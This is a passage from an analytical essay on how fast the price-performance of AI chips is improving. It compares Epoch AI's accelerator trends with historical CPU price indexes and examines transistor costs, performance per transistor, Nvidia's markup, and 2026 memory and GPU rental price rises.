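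Even so, the calculation removes an apparent gap between desktop processors and AI accelerators. Converted directly, a 42 percent annual price decline is a 72 percent annual gain in price-performance, much faster than AI accelerators improve now. With b set to 1, the gain after 2004 is at most about 45 percent a year, the same as Epoch AI's current-dollar rate.

### What the rate does to a forecast

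For a developer with a fixed budget, the choice of series matters a great deal.

| Assumed trend | Gain over five years | Years to a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 49 percent a year (Epoch AI, 2026) | 7.3-fold | 5.8 |
| Doubling every 2.46 years (Epoch AI, 2022) | 4.1-fold | 8.2 |
| Tenfold in 17 years (AI Impacts, 32-bit) | 2.0-fold | 17 |

The uncertainty within a single series is also large. The 90 percent interval around the 49 percent trend implies a five-year gain between 4.7-fold and 12.6-fold.

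In the Epoch AI data, spending on AI chips rose about 16-fold, from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold, so the compute sold per quarter grew about 40-fold. On a logarithmic scale, performance per dollar accounts for only a quarter of that growth.

The split between spending and price-performance depends heavily on the starting date. From the first quarter of 2024, spending grew 2.7-fold and price-performance 2.5-fold, so the two contributed almost equally. The 2.5-fold gain in price-performance between the first and last quarters is only about 40 percent a year. The fitted trend is steeper because price-performance stayed flat for more than a year and then rose quickly.

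The choice of price index matters most in forecasts where the investment boom ends. If spending keeps growing 2.7-fold a year, its average pace over the whole period, quarterly sales of compute will be 1,000 times higher in about 4.9 years with price-performance growing 49 percent a year, and in 6.1 years at the slow 32-bit rate from AI Impacts. If spending stays flat, reaching that level takes 17 years at the faster rate and 51 at the slower one.

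Individual developers are still increasing their budgets quickly. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

The best-known forecast built on these quantities is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report. Cotra estimated how much computation training a transformative AI might take, partly by comparison with the human brain, and then asked when someone could afford it. Epoch AI quotes the draft as assuming that FLOP/s per dollar would be doubling about every 2.5 years around 2025. This is faster than the three to four years per doubling that Cotra saw between 2008 and 2018, but slower than Moore's law.

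The assumption that compute per dollar doubles every 2.5 years held up fairly well. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, concludes that Cotra was close on both hardware prices and spending. The largest error was in algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. Cotra assumed about 30 percent a year, while later data suggested about 200 percent. Over five years, replacing the 2.5-year doubling with growth of 49 percent a year increases the compute a dollar buys by less than a factor of two, while correcting the rate of algorithmic progress reduces the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about 65.

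Later models treat hardware prices in different ways. Epoch AI's interactive alternative to Cotra's model multiplies investment by price-performance and lets users adjust both. Another Epoch AI projection, of how many large models developers will train, varies investment between scenarios but uses the same price-performance in all of them. Whitfill and colleagues extend the 2018–2025 trend. *Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025), part of the AI 2027 scenario, instead starts from bottlenecks in the chip supply chain and counts output in units equivalent to one Nvidia H100. Estimating supply this way does not require a price index, but calculating what a given budget can buy does.

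## What carries over from CPUs to AI chips, and whether Moore's law has slowed

The three factors behind the price of computing performance provide a way to compare CPUs with AI chips:

price per unit of performance = cost per transistor × transistors per unit of performance × markup

CPU prices are a good guide to AI chip prices only if these factors behave similarly for both. Cost per transistor mostly does, because both are made in the same kind of factory. But AI chips benefit more from extra transistors than desktop processors do, and they are sold in a very different market.

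### Cost per transistor

Most of the evidence that Moore's law has slowed concerns transistor costs. New technology nodes arrived about every three years until the mid-1990s and about every two years after that. According to Flamm, Intel kept to the two-year cycle until its 14-nanometer node in 2014, then took about five years to ship its first 10-nanometer processors.

Chipmakers had also lost their main way of offsetting the rising cost of processing wafers, the silicon discs from which they cut chips. Each new node raises that cost, and chipmakers used to compensate by moving to larger wafers. They last did so around 2002. Intel expected another move in about 2012, but it never happened. By 2014 Intel's processing cost per unit of area was about 2.5 times its 2002 level.

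Intel published two charts of its cost per transistor, one in 2012 and one in 2015, and they disagree about the same years. Flamm digitized both:

| Node | Period | Annual change, 2012 chart | Annual change, 2015 chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 to 65 nm | 2004–06 | −30% | −16% |
| 65 to 45 nm | 2006–07 | −28% | −18% |
| 45 to 32 nm | 2007–10 | −18% | −14% |
| 32 to 22 nm | 2010–12 | −18% | −13% |
| 22 to 14 nm | 2012–14 | not covered | −19% |

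Cost per transistor fell almost ninefold between the 90- and 22-nanometer nodes in Intel's 2012 chart, but less than fourfold in its 2015 chart. Flamm thinks Intel probably changed its definition of area per transistor, from the area on real chips to a theoretical figure that ignores the space needed for wiring. Intel cited charts like the 2015 one as evidence that Moore's law was continuing at its historical pace. But the faster cost declines at the end of that chart look impressive only in comparison with those of the early 2000s, which Intel had revised to be much slower.

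The delay at 10 nanometers mattered more than the choice of chart. Intel projected that the new node would cut the cost of a transistor by 41 percent. Had it arrived in late 2017, as Intel first planned, that would have been a decline of about 15 percent a year. Spread over the five and a quarter years that Intel took, it was less than 10 percent. (Flamm gives 21 percent for the original schedule, which would fit a gap of only about two and a quarter years.)

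Nvidia and AMD, the two main designers of GPUs, own no leading-edge factories and pay foundries to make their chips. Flamm cites a quality-adjusted price index for foundry wafers by Byrne, Kovak and Michaels, which fell 16 percent in 2005 and 8 percent in 2010. The index ends in 2010, just before foundry customers began to complain that transistors cost more at the next node, 20 nanometers, than at the previous one. Nvidia and AMD skipped that node and made graphics chips at 28 nanometers from 2011 until 2016. In 2015 a marketing director at Samsung, which also runs a foundry, said that cost per transistor had risen at 14 nanometers and would keep rising.

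Some of those complaints were about fixed costs. A set of photomasks, the stencils for printing a chip's circuits, cost at most $700,000 at the 130-nanometer node and $10 million to $18 million at 14 nanometers. Intel could spread that cost over hundreds of millions of processors, but a small design firm could not. Companies with the best-selling AI chips are closer to Intel's position. Epoch AI's figures imply that Nvidia sold about 800,000 H100s and H200s in the third quarter of 2024. Spread over that quarter's sales, even a $100 million set of masks would add about $125 to the cost of each chip, which sold for around $28,000.

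For the newest nodes, the public evidence is mostly press reports of what TSMC, the largest foundry, charges for a wafer. TechNode's *TSMC nears 2nm rollout with per wafer prices climbing to $30,000* (2025) relayed prices of $30,000 for a 2-nanometer wafer and up to $45,000 for a 1.4-nanometer wafer. A 3-nanometer wafer costs about $20,000, so $30,000 would be a 50 percent increase. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) cites a report that the increase is only 10 to 20 percent.

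The effect on cost per transistor depends on how many more transistors fit on the wafer. The website Live in the Future puts the density gain at 15 to 23 percent, though this figure needs better confirmation. If it is right, a 50 percent higher wafer price makes each transistor 22 to 30 percent more expensive. If the wafer price rises only 10 to 20 percent, the change in cost per transistor ranges from an 11 percent fall to a 4 percent rise. Design & Reuse argues that the long decline in cost per transistor has reached a turning point, but relies on the disputed 50 percent figure. Still, even the most favorable combination gives only an 11 percent fall for a whole node, compared with the traditional 50 percent.

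These wafer prices include TSMC's markup, and TSMC can charge more when its factories are full. They are also a small part of what the buyer of an AI chip pays. An H100 sells for $26,000, nearly as much as one of these wafers, and a wafer holds dozens of large chips. An extra $10,000 per wafer, spread over 50 working chips, adds $200 per chip.

### Transistors per unit of performance

CPU designers have found it harder and harder to turn transistors into speed. Flamm estimates that Intel desktop processors' scores on the SPEC integer tests, which cover work such as processing code and compressing video, rose 58 percent a year from 1995 to 2000. The rate was about 33 percent from 2000 to 2004 and 17 percent from 2005 to 2016. Designers added cores instead of raising clock speeds, but many programs could make little use of the extra cores. Heat was also a limit. Engineers projected that by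 2018 as much as half of a chip might have to stay switched off at any moment to prevent overheating.

Neural networks benefit much more from extra cores. Most of their computation is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Each entry in the result is a separate sum, so thousands of small circuits can compute different entries at once. A designer with twice as many transistors can build roughly twice as many of these circuits and keep most of them busy, if the data arrive in time.

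Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and has about 200 times the performance. The P100 has 15.3 billion transistors and the GPU in the GB300 has 208 billion, about 14 times as many. So over nine years the price per transistor fell by about 60 percent, or 10 percent a year, while performance per transistor rose almost 15-fold, or 35 percent a year. On a logarithmic scale, three-quarters of the improvement in price-performance came from higher performance per transistor.

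Cheaper transistors therefore explain only a minor part of the AI trend, so the trend could continue while Moore's law, measured by cost per transistor, slowed. But much of the gain per transistor came from adding Tensor Cores and moving to shorter number formats, and designers can't keep repeating those changes. The gain per transistor is closer to ninefold if the GB300 is scored on 8-bit instead of 4-bit arithmetic.

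These are also gains in peak performance, which a chip reaches only if its memory can keep up. In simplified form:

actual speed = the smaller of (peak speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte of data)

A chip could have a peak of 1,000 trillion operations per second and memory that delivers 3 trillion bytes per second. A program that performs 100 operations on each byte would run at 300 trillion operations per second, 30 percent of the peak. Doubling the chip's peak FLOP/s would not make this program faster. Slow connections between chips similarly limit jobs that run on many of them.

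*The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), describes high-bandwidth memory as an increasingly binding constraint as models grow. It therefore tracks the cost of a GPU per unit of bandwidth alongside its cost per FLOP/s, and both have fallen. By contrast, Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, expect FLOP counts to understate progress because they leave out improvements in memory capacity and in the connections between chips.

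Peak specifications can understate or overstate progress, depending on the kind of work. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold, so each unit of peak compute delivered nearly 80 percent more of this work than a year before. But SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* notes that some training jobs still get their best price-performance from the H100, although Epoch AI's peak measure gives the GB300 more than twice the H100's performance per dollar. The only general rule is that peak specifications overstate progress for programs whose bottleneck improved more slowly than peak speed.

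### Markup

Companies usually report a gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, instead of a markup. The two are easy to convert:

markup = 1 ÷ (1 − gross margin)

A 50 percent margin means the price is twice the cost, and a 75 percent margin means it is four times the cost. A rising markup slows the fall in prices, but once the markup levels off, prices fall as fast as costs again.

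According to Flamm, in 2010 Intel began a determined effort to raise its margins. It had settled an antitrust case with AMD, its main rival, the year before, and AMD was no longer much of a competitive threat. Higher average selling prices were a key part of the plan.

A rising markup alone is unlikely to explain why Flamm's price index almost stopped falling. In Intel's 2015 chart, cost per transistor fell about 16 percent a year from 2010 to 2014, while Flamm's index fell 3.5 percent a year. To account for the whole gap, markup would have had to rise by about two-thirds in less than four years, enough to lift a 50 percent gross margin to 70 percent. Some of the gap could instead come from less performance per transistor, from costs that fell more slowly than Intel's chart shows, or from improvements that Flamm's index misses. If prices fell about 10 percent a year, as the other evidence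 on CPUs suggests, a 50 percent margin would have needed to rise only to about 62 percent.

Nvidia has also been selling to buyers who had few good alternatives. Epoch AI describes Nvidia's margin as relatively high, which affects any comparison with Google's and Amazon's chips. Google and Amazon design AI chips mainly for their own data centers, so Epoch AI prices them at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners. That price leaves out the designer's profit, which Nvidia's prices include.

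Nvidia's profit margin could account for the TPU v6e's whole lead over the GB200 in performance per dollar, which was 3.3-fold at the end of 2025. If Nvidia sells the GB200 for 3.3 times its cost, a gross margin of 70 percent, the two chips cost the same per unit of performance before Nvidia's markup. A customer who rents a TPU also pays Google's margin, which is not included in the data.

This has not distorted the overall trend much so far. Without the TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2, average performance per dollar in the last quarter of 2025 would be about 6 percent lower. But Google's chips are becoming more important. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of TPUs shipped through Broadcom, Google's manufacturing partner, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Google and Broadcom have also begun selling TPUs to outside customers. When those sales enter the data at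 market prices, measured price-performance could fall even though the chips are the same.

### Memory and rental prices in 2026

Memory chips were once the clearest case of Moore's law. In Flamm's figures, the Bank of Korea's export price index for DRAM, the main working memory of computers, fell 38 percent a year from 2005 to 2011, then rose 2 percent a year until 2016.

In late 2025 memory prices began to rise sharply as cloud companies bought far more memory for AI. Contract prices for conventional DRAM rose 45 to 50 percent in the fourth quarter, according to Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026). The research firm TrendForce forecast a further rise of 90 to 95 percent for the next quarter in *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026). If that forecast was right, prices nearly tripled in six months. Increases have slowed since, and Evertiq's *AI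 keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) gives a forecast of a 10 to 15 percent increase for the last quarter of 2026.

A standard memory chip is the same product from one quarter to the next, so these increases need no quality adjustment. They come from a shortage, not a decline in the technology. In terms of the identity, memory makers' markups have risen, which raises costs for everyone who builds AI servers. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates memory's share of the big cloud companies' capital spending at 47 percent in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027. An index that covers only the accelerator, like Epoch AI's, misses most of these increases.

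GPU rents have risen too. SemiAnalysis, which sells rental data and helps arrange deals, found that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38 percent, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Demand for AI grew faster than supply, and expensive memory led some operators to delay or cancel new clusters. Most people in the industry had expected H100 rents to drop as the more efficient Blackwell chips arrived.

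Advertised rents are a poor guide to the rental market for AI chips, for much the same reason that Intel's price lists were a poor guide to CPU prices. Providers seldom change their on-demand rates, so when demand rises they sell out before they raise the posted price. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared a transaction index of $2.74 with a median advertised rate of $3.53, both for October.

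Another problem with averages of advertised rents is that the chips on offer change from month to month. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı 2026) shows the median on-demand rent for the newest group of GPUs rising from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, but some of the increase may just reflect more powerful chips joining the list. Korinek and McKelvey avoid both problems by assuming a constant rent for each type of GPU. This keeps quality fixed but would miss a shortage like the one in 2026.

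### The H100 under three measures

Epoch AI prices the H100 at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. These prices make it possible to apply the CPU researchers' competing methods to a single AI chip.

| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Matched-model index of the H100's purchase price | 2023–25 | −7% a year |
| H100 rent, one-year contract | October 2025–March 2026 | +38% in five months |
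| Performance per dollar of all AI chips sold | 2023–25 | +49% a year |

As with Intel's processors, the matched-model index misses most of the progress, because the old chip's price did not fall enough to match the new chip's performance per dollar. By the end of 2025, the GB300 offered 2.33 times as much performance per dollar as the H100, which would have had to sell for about $11,000 to match it.

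A weakness of the test is that Epoch AI models these prices instead of observing them in individual sales. It holds nearly every other price fixed, so the data cannot show whether Nvidia practices static pricing.

Spending on the H100 and H200 peaked at $23 billion in the third quarter of 2024 and fell to $0.6 billion by the last quarter of 2025. This fits Byrne and colleagues' assumption that outdated chips sell badly, although Nvidia may also have cut production of the older models. An index that gave the H100 the same weight in late 2025 as in 2024 would track a price hardly anyone was paying.

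The method for building CPU price indexes carries over to AI chips. An index has to compare new chips with old ones on a stated measure of performance, and weighting the chips by sales makes it much better. The warning about list prices applies even more strongly to AI chips, because some have no market price and advertised rental prices can be far from what customers pay.

Neither the 42 percent annual decline in Byrne and colleagues' CPU index nor the 3.5 percent in Flamm's is a good guide to how fast AI computing will get cheaper, because most of the gains in AI chips came from performance per transistor. For the same reason, the strong evidence that Moore's law has slowed in the sense of cost per transistor does not imply that AI price-performance has slowed yet.

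The slowdown would matter more if designers ran out of ways to get more performance from each transistor. Price-performance would then depend on markups and on transistor costs, which are now falling slowly if at all. Stronger competition could cut Nvidia's markup, but there is a limit to how far it can fall. Halving the markup would double performance per dollar only once, whereas on the 2023–25 trend it doubled every 1.7 years.
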